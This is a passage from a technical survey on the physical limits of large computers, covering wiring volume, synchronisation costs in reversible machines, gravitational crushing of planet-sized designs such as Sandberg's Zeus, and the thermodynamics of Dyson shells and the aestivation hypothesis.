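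They also conclude that parallelism in three dimensions can reduce a job's running time to no less than its square root. The exact power is doubtful, because their own rules allow a circuit of t³ gates to finish in time t. Working through those gates one at a time would take t³ steps, so parallelism would reduce the running time to its cube root. It is safer to conclude that the gain from parallelism is at most some fixed power.

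Even that weaker statement conflicts with the standard theory of parallel circuits, which ignores distance. In that theory, a tree of gates takes about 60 steps to find whether a list of 10¹⁸ bits contains an odd number of 1s. In three-dimensional space, the signals have to cross about a million element widths. Prada and Mali apply their limits to attention, the operation language models use to relate the words of a text, and find that adding parallel attention heads increases speed by a constant factor but doesn't change how it scales. Reversible hardware avoids the heat produced by erasing bits but is subject to the same limits on volume and surface.

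### Room for the links

Direct links between distant nodes avoid the slow, step-by-step traffic of a mesh, but they take up space. If a fixed share of links is long-range, the number of long links in a ball of radius r grows as r³, as the number of nodes does, and the length of each grows as r. Their total volume therefore grows as r⁴, while the ball's volume grows only as r³, so beyond some size the links no longer fit.

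The builder then has to space the nodes out, which makes the links longer still. Vitanyi calculated the resulting limit for the hypercube. N nodes with links of average length about r need a volume of about Nr, and the ball's volume is about r³, so N can grow only as r². (This ignores a slowly changing factor, because hypercube links are somewhat shorter than r.) Wiring thus makes the number of useful parts grow with the surface area instead of the volume, as heat does in an irreversible machine.

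If every unit in a mesh sends messages to random distant units, each message passes through a number of units proportional to r, so each unit spends most of its time relaying other units' traffic. The rate at which a unit can send its own long-distance messages falls as 1/r.

The shortage appears well before planetary size. Suppose links 0.1 micrometres wide, each carrying 10¹⁰ bits a second, filled the entire cross-section at the middle of the one-centimetre block. Together they would carry 10²⁰ bits a second between the two halves, or about 8 bits a second for each interlock on one side. Even when heat has slowed the interlocks to 45 MHz, each performs more than five million operations for every bit it can send across. The block's delay ratio is low enough for it to work as a single unit, but its interlocks can exchange very little data between the halves.

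Solid links can also block each other long before they fill the space. Pósfai, Szegedy and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of physicality on network structure*, simulated networks by joining random points in a cube with straight cylinders and rejecting any cylinder that overlapped an earlier one. The chance of fitting in a new link fell exponentially with its length, so long links became impossible first. This happened even when the links filled a negligible share of the volume. Links that bend can avoid some of these collisions, and light beams can cross freely, so this is a problem for careless wiring rather than a hard limit.

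### Zeus

Zeus, Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, is a ball of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It computes with reversible quantum-dot circuits that switch in about a picosecond. Sandberg divides it into nodes 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in a picosecond, so that each node has a delay ratio of 1. The ratio for Zeus as a whole is about 4×10¹⁰.

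Each node has 100 links, 99 to nearby nodes and one to a distant node. In this kind of network, called a small-world network, a short chain of links connects any two nodes. The long links are optical, with a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres and an average length of 12,000 kilometres. Each takes up an average of 1.2×10⁻⁷ cubic metres, the volume of about 4,400 nodes. Since two nodes share each link, there is half a long link per node, and the long links fill about 2,200 times the volume of the nodes.

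The nodes could form a central core, clusters throughout the interior, or an outer shell. Sandberg chooses the shell, which resembles the cortex of a brain, because it uses the volume most efficiently and is easiest to cool. The shell is 1,350 metres thick, and everything beneath it is wiring.

Sandberg gives the number of nodes as 5×10³⁷, but his other figures imply about 5×10²⁸. The nodes occupy about 1.4×10¹⁸ of the ball's 3.05×10²¹ cubic metres, and each node has a volume of 2.7×10⁻¹¹ cubic metres. The printed number must be a mistake, because even a ball packed solid with nodes would hold only about 10³². Several of his later figures depend on the printed number.

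| Property of Zeus | Sandberg's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5×10³⁷ | 5×10²⁸ |
| Links of all lengths | 2.5×10³⁹ | 2.5×10³⁰ |
| Operations per second, one per node per picosecond | 10⁴⁹ | 5×10⁴⁰ |
| Bits, if the shell were all memory | 10⁴⁷ | 7×10⁴⁵ |
| Highest noise temperature for 10⁶ bits a second per link | 10⁻¹³ K | 3×10⁻⁴ K |

The correction doesn't change the layout, because neither the ratio of 2,200 nor the thickness of the shell depends on the number of nodes. The computing speed falls by a factor of 200 million. The speed estimate was already uncertain, since a node has room for about 7×10¹⁴ interlocks and Sandberg himself thought that counting it as one processor could give a figure up to 12 powers of ten too low.

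The correction also makes Zeus more plausible in one respect. With its surface at 4 K, Zeus can radiate 10¹⁰ watts into space, which allows 2.6×10³² bit erasures a second. On the corrected figures, it can erase one bit for every 200 million operations, which is still a strict limit but much looser than the one bit per 4×10¹⁶ operations implied by the printed figures.

The thickness of the shell depends mainly on how wide the links are and what fraction of them are long-range. Sandberg's links are 0.1 micrometres wide, less than the wavelength of visible light. If they had to be a micrometre wide, the shell would be only 14 metres thick. If instead one link in 10,000 were long-range, the shell would be about 130 kilometres thick. With his original figures, the long links would take up as much room as the nodes at a radius of about 4 kilometres.

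Sandberg's calculation also assumes that the links fill the interior without gaps. Parallel fibres could come close to this, but fibres running straight between random points could not. A straight fibre across Zeus would run into about 2×10¹⁴ others, by the formula that Pósfai and colleagues use, so the builders would have to lay the fibres in orderly bundles. The bundles would have to bend, which would make the fibres longer and the shell thinner.

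### Bandwidth and the energy of a transmitted bit

Sending more data through each link would reduce the number of links needed, but it takes more energy per bit. Claude Shannon's formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry without errors is

C = B log₂(1 + P/N),

where C is in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the channel uses, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Thermal noise at temperature T has a power of kTB. A channel that carries one bit a second per hertz therefore needs a signal as strong as the noise, and spends kT of energy on each bit. At ten bits a second per hertz, each bit takes 102 kT. Spreading the signal over a wider range of frequencies reduces the energy, but never below kT ln 2 per bit.

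Sandberg rounds this minimum to kT. At room temperature, kT is about twice the heat the example device produces per operation at full speed, and more than 400 times the heat per operation in the one-centimetre block running at 45 MHz.

The signal has to carry this energy, but the receiver may be able to recover much of it, unlike the heat of erasure. Sandberg expects the losses to be a few orders of magnitude smaller than the energy in circulation. The machine would also need somewhere to store energy when traffic dropped.

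Because light comes in photons, a beam's power also limits how fast it can carry data. If the receiver can detect only the energy and arrival time of each photon, a one-watt beam can carry at most 2×10¹⁷ bits a second, so each bit takes at least about 1,200 kT at room temperature. The maximum rate grows as the square root of the power. Splitting one watt equally among 100 separate channels would therefore allow ten times the data rate of a single channel. Using more links reduces the energy needed per bit but takes up more space.

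Zeus's heat budget of 10¹⁰ watts allows 4×10⁻²¹ watts for each link. If all the signal energy turned to heat, a link with noise at 4 K could carry only about 70 bits a second. To reach the million bits a second that Sandberg calls modest, the receivers would have to recover all but one part in 14,000 of the energy. With the number of links he prints, they could lose no more than one part in 10¹³.

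Photon energy limits the long optical links more than noise does. Even if these links could use the whole heat budget, each could lose only about one photon of green light per second. At one photon per bit, a link carrying a million bits per second would have to recover all but a millionth of the light's energy.

Sandberg also considers sending data as small pieces of matter. At the density he gives for molecular memory, a kilogram of diamond-like material would hold about 1.4×10²⁴ bits. Accelerating it to 100 metres a second takes slightly less than kT of energy per bit at room temperature, and the receiver could recover some of that energy when stopping it. The material would take about two days to cross Zeus, while light would take 0.06 seconds.

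## The cost of communication between reversible nanocomputers

A message is useful only if the receiver is in the right state to accept it. In a conventional computer, whichever processor is ready first waits for the other. Earley found in the second part of *Engines of Parsimony* that a reversible computer short of energy cannot do this efficiently, because waiting is irreversible. A larger machine has less power and cooling for each part, which slows the work each part does alone and slows communication between parts much more.

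### Why waiting costs energy

If a computing unit reaches a meeting point and stays there, unchanged, until its partner arrives, waits of many different lengths end in the same state, which amounts to erasing information. If the same events ran backwards, the unit would have to leave the meeting point at some moment, but nothing in its state would determine when. The energy this erasure dissipates goes unnoticed in a conventional processor, which discards information at every step anyway.

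Earley mainly considers the Brownian computer, whose steps go forwards only slightly more often than backwards. She compares two such computers to wagons on railway tracks that cross. Each track has a barrier at the crossing that opens only when both wagons are there. A wagon that arrives early bumps against its barrier and will probably drift back down the track. Its slight forward tendency keeps it near the crossing, but it is seldom at the barrier.

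Let λ be the number of raw steps a wagon takes per second in either direction, p and q the probabilities that a step goes forwards or backwards, and b = p − q the bias. On open track the wagon makes bλ net steps a second. Held up at the barrier, it settles into a pattern in which the probability of finding it n steps short of the crossing is

(b/p)(q/p)ⁿ.

A wagon is therefore at the crossing with probability b/p, or about 2b when the bias is small. Two independent wagons are both there with probability about 4b², so they meet at a rate of order b²λ.

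The bias b shrinks as a machine grows, because free energy (energy that can drive steps forwards) enters through the surface but has to supply the whole volume. For a ball of radius R, b falls as 1/√R. If the ball becomes 100 times wider, each unit computes a tenth as fast and meets its partners a hundredth as often. Earley writes that communication tends to "freeze out" in very large machines.

In the one-centimetre block of the example device, heat slows the interlocks by a factor of 224. If 1/224 is treated as a bias, local work would run at 45 MHz and synchronisation at about 200 kHz, give or take a small constant factor. This is only an analogy, because rod logic slows down by moving its rods more gently, not by letting them wander. A true Brownian machine with the same cooling and raw step rate would have a bias between 1/300 and 1/500 and would synchronise at roughly 50 to 100 kHz.

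An irreversible block with the same cooling could run its elements at about 150 kHz, which is similar to the rate at which Brownian units can interact. Each interaction erases roughly a bit, so cooling limits how often units can interact about as much as it limits how often they could erase a bit. Reversibility therefore speeds up the computing that Brownian units do on their own, but not their communication.

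### What Earley proved

Earley treats the positions of all the units taking part in a meeting as a single point wandering on a grid, with one dimension for each unit. The problem is then to find the average time the point takes to reach the meeting place. Information alone gives a rough answer. The units could be in many combinations of positions before the meeting but only one at the meeting, so the machine has to erase the difference in entropy. When the bias is small, the free energy reaching a unit lets it erase at most about 2b²λ natural units of entropy a second, which is where the b² comes from.

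She also solved one case exactly. If one of two units is already at the meeting point and the other is a single step short of it, the average time until both are there is

1/(bλ) + p/(b²λ),

where λ is now the combined step rate of the pair. The first term is the time for an ordinary net step, and the second is the penalty for synchronising. At a bias of 1/224 the penalty is about 112 times as long as the step.

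For units that start further away, Earley found upper and lower bounds instead of an exact answer, and both include a penalty of order 1/b². Simulations running to several quadrillion steps agreed with the bounds. If the units start many times 1/b steps from the meeting point, the journey takes longer than the penalty. So in the block, meetings spaced many thousands of local steps apart would add little to the running time.

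Meetings of three or more units are much worse, with a penalty of order 1/bᵈ for d units, but a designer can replace them with a series of meetings between pairs. Other changes to the design help less. A unit could leave a packet of data at the meeting point for its partner to collect, so that the two need not be there at exactly the same step. This creates a window that shortens the wait for units that start close by, but the penalty is again of order 1/b² for units that start further away than the window's width. A unit could also count while it waits and count back down after the meeting, which makes waiting reversible, but the counters wander too, and the penalty is no smaller.

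### Clockwork and bicycle chains

The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* says that the result applies to every kind of reversible computer, including quantum ones, but gives only a short argument for this. If a unit's partner arrives at an unpredictable time, the unit has to wait and so loses at least one bit of information. There would be no penalty if arrival times were perfectly predictable, but heat prevents them from being so in any real machine.

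Earley's thesis narrows the claim in response to a thought experiment by Frank, its external examiner. Frank imagined a lattice of clockwork computing units driven by motors, with bicycle chains linking the axles of neighbouring units. If one unit gets ahead, the chain holds it back and pulls its neighbour forward by an equal amount, so keeping them together takes little extra power. Friction still grows as the square of the speed, so the machine's total output still follows the square-root law. Units far apart may drift out of step, but this does no harm as long as messages pass only between neighbours that are in step.

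Earley turned this into a two-part conjecture. The first part is that units running independently cannot stay in step, so they incur the penalty. The second is that units coupled by a force that grows as they get out of step can in principle communicate with an arbitrarily small penalty, if the program has both ready at the right time. A message that the receiver does not expect still incurs the penalty. The argument is plausible, but neither part has been proved for all architectures.

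Rod logic, in which a drive mechanism moves the rods, is closer to Frank's clockwork than to the wagons. The 200 kHz figure is therefore a concern for loosely coupled machines, such as DNA computers in solution, and probably not a limit on a well-designed block of rod logic. Another of Frank's designs is an intermediate case, in which pulses travel along superconducting wires and change the state of the devices they meet. The pulses never run backwards, but they are not coupled to one another. Under Earley's conjecture the penalty applies to them, although good engineering could keep the drift between them very small.

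The choice of machine matters most for programs whose parts exchange data constantly. One of Frank and Knight's main arguments for reversible hardware was its advantage in simulating physical systems on a grid. Earley finds that independent Brownian units lose this advantage, whereas suitably coupled units could keep it. Either kind of machine can run brute-force searches and random sampling with little loss, because the parts of these programs rarely need to exchange data.

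Whether a machine needs a remedy also depends on its size. Earley expects Brownian machines up to about a metre across to have a bias of 0.1 or more, so they may not need one. The one-centimetre block has a much smaller bias because its raw steps are so fast that the available cooling can support net progress on only a small share of them.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to let only a few units synchronise at any moment and to give each of them more free energy from a separate supply. If a share of about b of the units is synchronising and receives about half the machine's supply, the bias of those units rises to roughly √b. They then synchronise at a rate of about bλ, which is the ordinary speed of local work. In the block, one unit in 224 could be synchronising at any moment, at about 45 MHz.

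This leaves the machine's total number of meetings unchanged, since one unit in 224 meeting 45 million times a second gives the same total as every unit meeting 200,000 times a second. But it lets the builder concentrate meetings where they matter most, while the other units work alone. Earley suggests a permanent version of this arrangement, in which a thin outer shell with plenty of free energy runs the programs that need constant synchronisation and the interior does independent work.

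The second remedy is to have no separate units. A quantum computer protected by very frequent error checks could in theory run as a single serial machine, at the full rate the square-root law allows for its whole volume. It would imitate parallel programs by switching between them, as a computer with one processor does. This design gives up true parallelism and depends on controlling the entire machine as one object.

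In *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, Earley (2022) proves the square-root law more generally, for quantum computers in contact with warm surroundings, and doubts that this remedy is practical. It works only if the error checks treat the whole machine as a single system or the machine's parts are thermally isolated from one another, and Earley considers both unlikely. Otherwise, noise enters each part across its boundaries with its neighbours, and the protection fails.

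Signal delay looks like an even greater obstacle. If the one-centimetre block performed its roughly 10²⁷ operations a second one after another, light would travel less than a thousandth of the width of a proton between steps. A step could use the result of the previous one only if both happened in practically the same place.

### Sharing memory

A Brownian unit the size of a molecule has little room for memory, so it would have to borrow some from a common pool and return it later. In the third part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley finds a similar difficulty here: each withdrawal leaves less memory in the pool, so the next is less likely to succeed and more likely to reverse itself. A unit with a small bias can overcome only a slight imbalance.

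If the pieces of memory float freely, the units can use only a fraction of about 2b of the pool without extra delay, where b is the bias. At a bias of 1/224, that is less than one percent. A central store is no better, because the distance to it grows with the size of the machine, and a trip takes time of order 1/b³, compared with 1/b for an ordinary net step.

The best scheme Earley found attaches pieces of the memory to carrier molecules that can each hold several, and has each unit save up free energy before each exchange. This makes the whole pool available, but an exchange takes time of order 1/b^(3/2). In the block, it would take about 15 times as long as a local step, so a unit could make roughly three million exchanges a second. Earley conjectures that no scheme can do better.

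Saving up free energy also works for other reactions that would not otherwise go forwards. Living cells do something similar to make ATP, their main fuel. The enzyme that makes it lets about 11 protons flow across a membrane for every three ATP molecules it produces. Earley's general version adds a molecular counter that adjusts the amount saved to what the reaction needs. This takes a time between 1/b^(3/2) and 1/b², so in the worst case using a shared resource is as slow as synchronising with another unit, because the unit and the counter must likewise both be ready at once.

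### Hanson's reversible agents

Earley's analysis concerns units inside one machine. *Reversible Agents* (Hanson 1992) considers the related case of robots with reversible computers for brains, which would have to keep observing the world, acting on it and talking to each other indefinitely. Reversible computing works well for a calculation that starts with an input and ends with an answer, but Hanson argued that an agent has to waste bits in several further ways.

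Some goals require free energy even if all the work is done reversibly. If a finished bridge has less entropy than the materials it came from, the builder has to use free energy to make up the difference, and could recover that energy only by taking the bridge apart. Scaffolding need not use up any free energy in principle, because the builder can reverse that work once the bridge is up.

An agent that runs forever in a finite memory must also erase some information, because it cannot keep or undo its whole history. Hanson adapted Bennett's checkpoint method so that several computing units work forwards while others undo earlier work. The agent then erases one register (a fixed block of memory) at the end of each period. With 2n units and k-fold branching, a period lasts kⁿ cycles, so an agent with ten units and fourfold branching would erase one register every 1,024 cycles.

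Hanson thought that sensing would probably use the most free energy. The paper's example is a robot in a maze that feels for walls with four sliding rods. If the walls never move, the robot can find food, retrace its path and undo each measurement on the way back, which leaves no record to erase. If a wall has moved, the old measurement no longer matches the maze, and the robot has to use free energy to erase it. The robot can use less by quickly summarizing its measurements as something more stable, such as a note that a passage is a dead end, and then undoing the measurements before the walls change.

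As hardware improves, sensing accounts for a larger share of the waste. Suppose friction in each of the ten units wastes a thousandth of a register per cycle, and a tenth of what the agent observes goes out of date within a period. By Hanson's formula, sensing then wastes more than friction once the agent takes in more than a tenth of a register per cycle. If friction fell tenfold, so would that threshold. Hanson called the model crude, and his timetable was wrong. He expected ordinary logic to lose less than one bit per operation by 2015, but chips were then still losing about a million times the Landauer limit.

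The importance of sensing came up again in an online discussion, *RE: Minds, Machines, and the Multiverse* (Finney, 2000). One participant argued that only the irreversibility of the computer's own hardware matters, whatever its data represent. Finney replied that a robot can make a measurement and reverse it without wasting energy, but that the reversal also depends on the outside world. Finney and Hanson seem to be right on this point, since even perfect hardware cannot undo a measurement of something that has since changed unpredictably.

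Talking to other agents can dissipate much less energy than observing nature, because other agents can cooperate. If the sender still remembers a message, the receiver can "unsend" it after use, for instance by returning the tape it came on, so neither has to erase anything. Hanson's agents store their messages and start their long periods at about the same time, so each message needs to travel only once in each direction. If a message takes longer than a period to arrive, one side has to use energy to erase it.

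This appears to contradict Earley's result, but Hanson assumed that the two agents' clocks agree closely enough for messages to arrive by predictable deadlines, and allowed only a few bits for correcting drift. Hanson later noted in *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience* (2001) that a reversible computer needs a small bias to make progress. Independent units in such a machine lack clocks that agree. Frank's chained clockwork would have them, so the low-dissipation communication Hanson described should be possible there.

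## Gravity, matter and energy supply at planetary and stellar size

A one-centimetre block of nanocomputers weighs a few grams, and its own gravity doesn't affect how it works. In a machine the size of a planet, the outer layers press on the inner ones hard enough that they could break the bonds between atoms. Such a machine also needs a planet's worth of raw material. A swarm of machines around a star can use all the energy the star gives off.

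### The largest diamond ball

Sandberg estimates how big a solid ball of diamond can get before its own weight crushes it.

1. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are a distance l = 1.54×10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, and the bond between them has an energy E of 6×10⁻¹⁹ J. A pressure P pushes on each atom with a force of about Pl². Moving the atom through one bond length takes work Pl³.
2. The crystal fails when this work equals the bond energy, so the critical pressure is E/l³, or 1.64×10¹¹ pascals. That is 0.164 terapascals (TPa), about 1.6 million atmospheres.
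3. The pressure at the centre of a ball of uniform density ρ and radius R is 2πGρ²R²/3, where G is the gravitational constant.
4. Setting the two pressures equal gives a largest radius of about 9,760 km, half as large again as the Earth's, and a mass of 2.3 Earths.

The second step is crude, because pressure from all sides makes diamond denser without destroying it. Measurements in presses at up to 0.15 TPa follow the smooth curve that theory predicts. To reach much higher pressures, Smith, Eggert and colleagues, in *Ramp compression of diamond to five terapascals*, used 176 laser beams to drive a pressure wave through diamond, raising the pressure gradually over about 20 nanoseconds to limit heating. At 5 TPa the sample was 3.7 times as dense as at the start.

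At high enough pressure, carbon's stable form changes from diamond to a denser crystal called BC8. In *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the first direct identification of BC8, in carbon that had melted and then crystallised at an estimated 0.83 to 1.0 TPa. They note that diamond survived to 2 TPa in an earlier experiment without changing into BC8.

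*Model of Ramp Compression of Diamond from Ab Initio Simulations* (2021) points out that these laser experiments measure the stress along one direction, which equals the pressure only if the diamond behaves like a fluid. To do so, it must have been far above its melting temperature; if it stayed cool, it kept some strength and the stress differed between directions.

Even so, 0.164 TPa is too low a limit for solid diamond. Smith and colleagues calculate that a pure-carbon planet of ten Earth masses, more than four times the mass Sandberg's estimate allows, would have a central pressure of about 0.8 TPa. That is still below the pressure at which BC8 should replace diamond. At diamond's ordinary density, a planet would need 25 Earth masses to reach 0.8 TPa, but compression makes a real planet denser, so it needs less mass.

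Working machinery is more fragile than solid diamond because rod logic needs gaps for its rods to slide in, and the walls around those gaps must resist collapsing inward. Whether they do depends on the diamond's strength. Smith and colleagues found that diamond stopped behaving elastically at a stress of 0.11 TPa, which gives a maximum radius of about 8,000 km in Sandberg's formula. The gaps would lower this further by concentrating the stress. So the 9,760 km limit is probably too low for solid diamond and too high for a ball with machinery at its centre.

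Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized design, would have a central pressure of 0.14 TPa (about 1.4 million atmospheres). The pressure at the bottom of its outer shell of nodes would be about 400 atmospheres, so the wiring would bear most of the weight.

### Ways round the limit

The simplest remedy is to make the ball less dense. In Sandberg's formula, halving the density doubles the largest radius and quadruples the mass, though signals take twice as long to cross. This assumes the critical pressure stays the same. If the builder lowers the density by leaving half the volume empty, the remaining material carries twice the stress, and the largest radius and mass each rise by only about 41 percent.

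Rotation can support part of the weight. A diamond ball of any size would be weightless at its equator if it turned once every 1.75 hours. The spin would not support the poles, however, so the ball would flatten.

Sandberg also describes using moving streams of mass to support structures. A ground station fires magnetic pellets upwards, and a platform is pushed up as it turns them back with magnetic fields. Inside a giant computer, two streams circling the equator in opposite directions could form an arch for other parts to hang from. The pellets radiate energy whenever they change direction, in proportion to the square of their acceleration, and the builder has to spread the magnetic forces through the whole structure.

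Another suggestion is to charge every component so that electric repulsion cancels gravity. This would take only about one surplus electron for every two micrograms of matter, but on a ball the size of Zeus the field at the surface would reach 10¹¹ volts per metre. An electron crossing a single bond length in that field would gain four times the energy of the bond. Sandberg warns that strong enough fields would break the components up, and on these figures the field of a planet-sized ball would be strong enough to do so.

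Splitting the machine into pieces on separate orbits keeps it from being crushed under its own weight, since the pieces no longer rest on one another. The drawbacks are long delays, constant steering to avoid collisions, and pieces that block each other's light. Sandberg sees no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced system other than the available material and energy.

### Near gravitational collapse

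Any machine becomes a black hole if enough of its mass lies within a small enough radius. For a non-rotating body of mass M, this critical radius is 2GM/c². At a fixed density, mass grows as the cube of the body's radius, so the critical radius of a large enough body equals its actual radius. Earley calculates that this happens at 4×10¹¹ metres for matter as dense as water, nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For diamond, it happens at about 2×10¹¹ metres, some 22,000 times the radius of Sandberg's largest ball.

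Beyond this size, the mass can grow only in proportion to R. The output of a reversible machine is limited by the square root of the product of its cooling and its number of elements. Cooling still grows as R², but the number of elements now grows only as R, so output grows as R^(3/2) instead of R^(5/2). Each element has more surface to cool it as the machine grows, so it can run faster. Once every element is at top speed, output grows only as R. The output of an irreversible machine eventually grows only as R too.

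The last stage hardly matters in practice. With Drexler's cooling design, the example device would reach it only when the largest permitted mass formed a shell 0.2 micrometres thick and about 7×10²⁸ metres in radius, more than a hundred times the radius of the observable universe.

Mass also slows time, so a computer deep in a gravitational field appears to run slowly to a distant user. The effect is worst at the centre of a solid ball. In a hollow shell, no part is deeper in the field than the shell itself. Earley compares the two at 9/8 of the critical radius, where a solid ball becomes unstable. The ball appears to run at 0.17 of its normal speed on average, and a thin shell of the same mass and radius at a third, so the shell delivers about twice as much computation.

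This comparison leaves out the strength of materials. No solid shell of that size could hold itself up, and a swarm would have to be less compact, because there are no stable orbits so close to collapse.

Sandberg's most extreme design, Chronos, has the same problem at a much smaller size. It packs about 5×10³⁵ kg of quark matter, roughly 100,000 times the maximum mass of a neutron star, into a ball 100 km in radius. Without rotation, that mass would be a black hole at any radius below 740,000 km. Sandberg relies on rotation and very fast streams of mass to support it, but gives no calculation to show that they could.

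### Zeus's energy budget

Zeus runs on fusion reactors outside its radiation shield. Its heat budget follows from its surface temperature of 4 K, allowing for what it absorbs from a 3 K sky:

4πR²σ(4⁴ − 3⁴) ≈ 10¹⁰ watts.

This is only the output of about ten large power stations.

Correcting errors could use up the entire energy budget. If the shell were entirely memory, the budget would cover one correction per bit every 800,000 years. Thermal errors are negligible at 4 K, and Sandberg expects most errors to come from cosmic rays, which shielding can reduce.

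A warmer Zeus could tolerate far more non-thermal errors. At 300 K it could erase 1.6×10³⁸ bits a second, enough to correct each bit every 16 months, but thermal errors would be more common. Sandberg derives a formula for the largest machine that can keep up with both kinds of error. For barriers of 10⁻¹⁹ J and one non-thermal error per bit every million seconds, the best temperature is about 480 K. Zeus would therefore benefit from being so cold only if its shielding were extremely good.

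### Uranos and the best size for a shell

Uranos, Sandberg's second design, is a swarm of solar collectors and computers orbiting a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance. Its raw material is everything in the solar system outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium, about 1.7×10²⁶ kg. That is 16 times the mass of Zeus, although only part of it is carbon. A signal between distant nodes takes 660 seconds on average.

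Sandberg calculates that Uranos erases 7.9×10⁴⁵ bits a second at 395 K. This rate is too low for the stated assumptions. It is based on a power of 3×10²⁵ watts, but 30 percent of the star's 4×10²⁶ watts is 1.2×10²⁶ watts, which gives 3.2×10⁴⁶ bits a second. Sandberg also says that Uranos can erase 10²² times as many bits as Zeus, but the printed rates differ by a factor of only 3×10¹³.

If all its material went into nodes like those of Zeus, Uranos would have about 2×10³³ of them and could erase several bits for every step that a node takes. Zeus can erase only one bit per 200 million steps. Sandberg suggests using the swarm for processing and placing machines like Zeus further out as memory.

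Moving the swarm outwards would make it colder, and so make each erasure cheaper. Sandberg works out the best distance for a complete shell around the star. Let L be the star's output, T the shell's temperature and T₀ the 3 K background. Sandberg takes the share of the energy available for work to be 1 − T₀/T, so the shell can erase

I = (L/(kT ln 2)) × (1 − T₀/T)

bits a second. Writing x for T₀/T, this is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. The best temperature is therefore twice the background, or 6 K. The shell has to radiate L more than it absorbs, so

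L = 4πr²σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴) = 60πr²σT₀⁴,

which gives a radius r of 6.8×10¹⁴ metres, or 26 light-days. The formula allows such a shell 3.5×10⁴⁸ erasures a second. Sandberg prints 1.2×10⁵⁰, which seems to be another slip.

Sandberg calls the shell far too large to be practical. If all the solar system's material except hydrogen and helium were spread over it at the density of diamond, the film would be about 8 nanometres thick, or two to three interlocks. A signal would take 52 days to cross the shell. Sandberg concludes that feasible shells will either use most of their energy for cooling or beam it to computers elsewhere.

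### Wright's analysis of nested shells

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found no best radius of this kind. A Dyson sphere is any shell or swarm that captures most of a star's light, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Wright assumes that it must radiate away as much energy as it receives, which fixes its temperature once its radius is known. The radiation leaving it carries more entropy than the starlight coming in. That difference is the most entropy the computer can create, and dividing by k ln 2 gives the number of bits it can erase each second:

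r = (4/3) × (L/(k ln 2)) × (1/T − 1/T*),

where r is now the erasure rate and T* is the star's surface temperature. The factor of 4/3 is there because radiation carries more entropy for its energy than ordinary heat flow does.

The two results differ because Sandberg treats the shell as the hot side of the engine, while Wright treats the star as the hot side and the shell as the cold one. Wright's choice is better because the energy arrives as starlight at several thousand kelvins. In Wright's formula, a larger, colder shell always has a higher rate, but the rate grows only as the fourth root of the shell's mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 percent.

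Wright leaves out the radiation arriving from space. Including it limits the rate to L/(kT₀ ln 2), or 1.4×10⁴⁹ erasures a second. A shell approaches this limit as it grows and cools towards 3 K.

| Machine | Surface temperature | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 4 K | 2.6×10³² |
| Uranos, 30 percent efficient | 395 K | 3.2×10⁴⁶ |
| Ideal shell at the Earth's distance (Wright's formula) | 395 K | 1.3×10⁴⁷ |
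| Shell at 26 light-days (Sandberg's formula) | 6 K | 3.5×10⁴⁸ |
| Same shell (Wright's formula with background) | 6 K | 8.7×10⁴⁸ |

Going from the Earth's distance to 26 light-days takes 20 million times the area and increases the number of erasures by a factor of 66. Reversible computers would gain only the square root of that factor, so the same number of elements would run about eight times faster.

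Robert Bradbury's proposal, the Matrioshka brain, places shells inside one another, with each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright's formula shows why nesting doesn't help a computer at the Landauer limit. With an inner shell at T₁ and an outer one at T₂, the inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer one's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. Their sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same as for the outer shell alone. If the engines that power the computers are less than ideal, an inner shell lowers the total.

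Nesting shells does help when each operation needs the same energy at any temperature, because the same starlight can then do work several times. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could together do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell cannot exceed that output. A Matrioshka brain might therefore suit computers that use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit.

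These limits apply to ideal shells. A rigid shell around a star would not be stable, so a real Dyson sphere would probably be a swarm. If its members don't steer to avoid shadowing one another, some starlight escapes between them and some members shade others. Wright estimates that the best swarm for computing orbits at about 70 percent of the radius of a complete shell with the same area.

### Waiting for a colder universe

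As space expands, the background radiation cools, and erasing a bit could take less energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilisations might therefore store their energy and wait, which would also explain why nobody has seen them. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. In about 1.4 trillion years the background will reach its minimum temperature of around 2.7×10⁻³⁰ K, which is set by the expansion. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now.

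Most of this gain is unattainable even by their own figures. Near the lowest temperature, a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Their more realistic case assumes cooling only to 10⁻⁸ K, where quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of errors. This reduces the gain from 10³⁰ to about 3×10⁸.

The machine also has to run slowly, because its own heat keeps it warmer than the sky. Using a fixed store of energy 10,000 times more slowly allows only ten times as many erasures in total. Even if the sky were completely cold, Zeus at 4 K could shed only 46 percent more heat.

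Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum possible entropy and its actual entropy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of data at any temperature. If a civilisation has two bodies, one hotter than the other, an ideal engine running between them can power erasures and put the unwanted entropy into the colder body until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends only on the two bodies, so waiting for the sky to cool gains nothing.

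The original argument assumed in effect that entropy must go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues agree that this can waste a later opportunity, because nobody can retrieve the entropy once the radiation has escaped. But a civilisation need not put entropy there while it has matter that is out of equilibrium, and the present universe contains a great deal of such matter.

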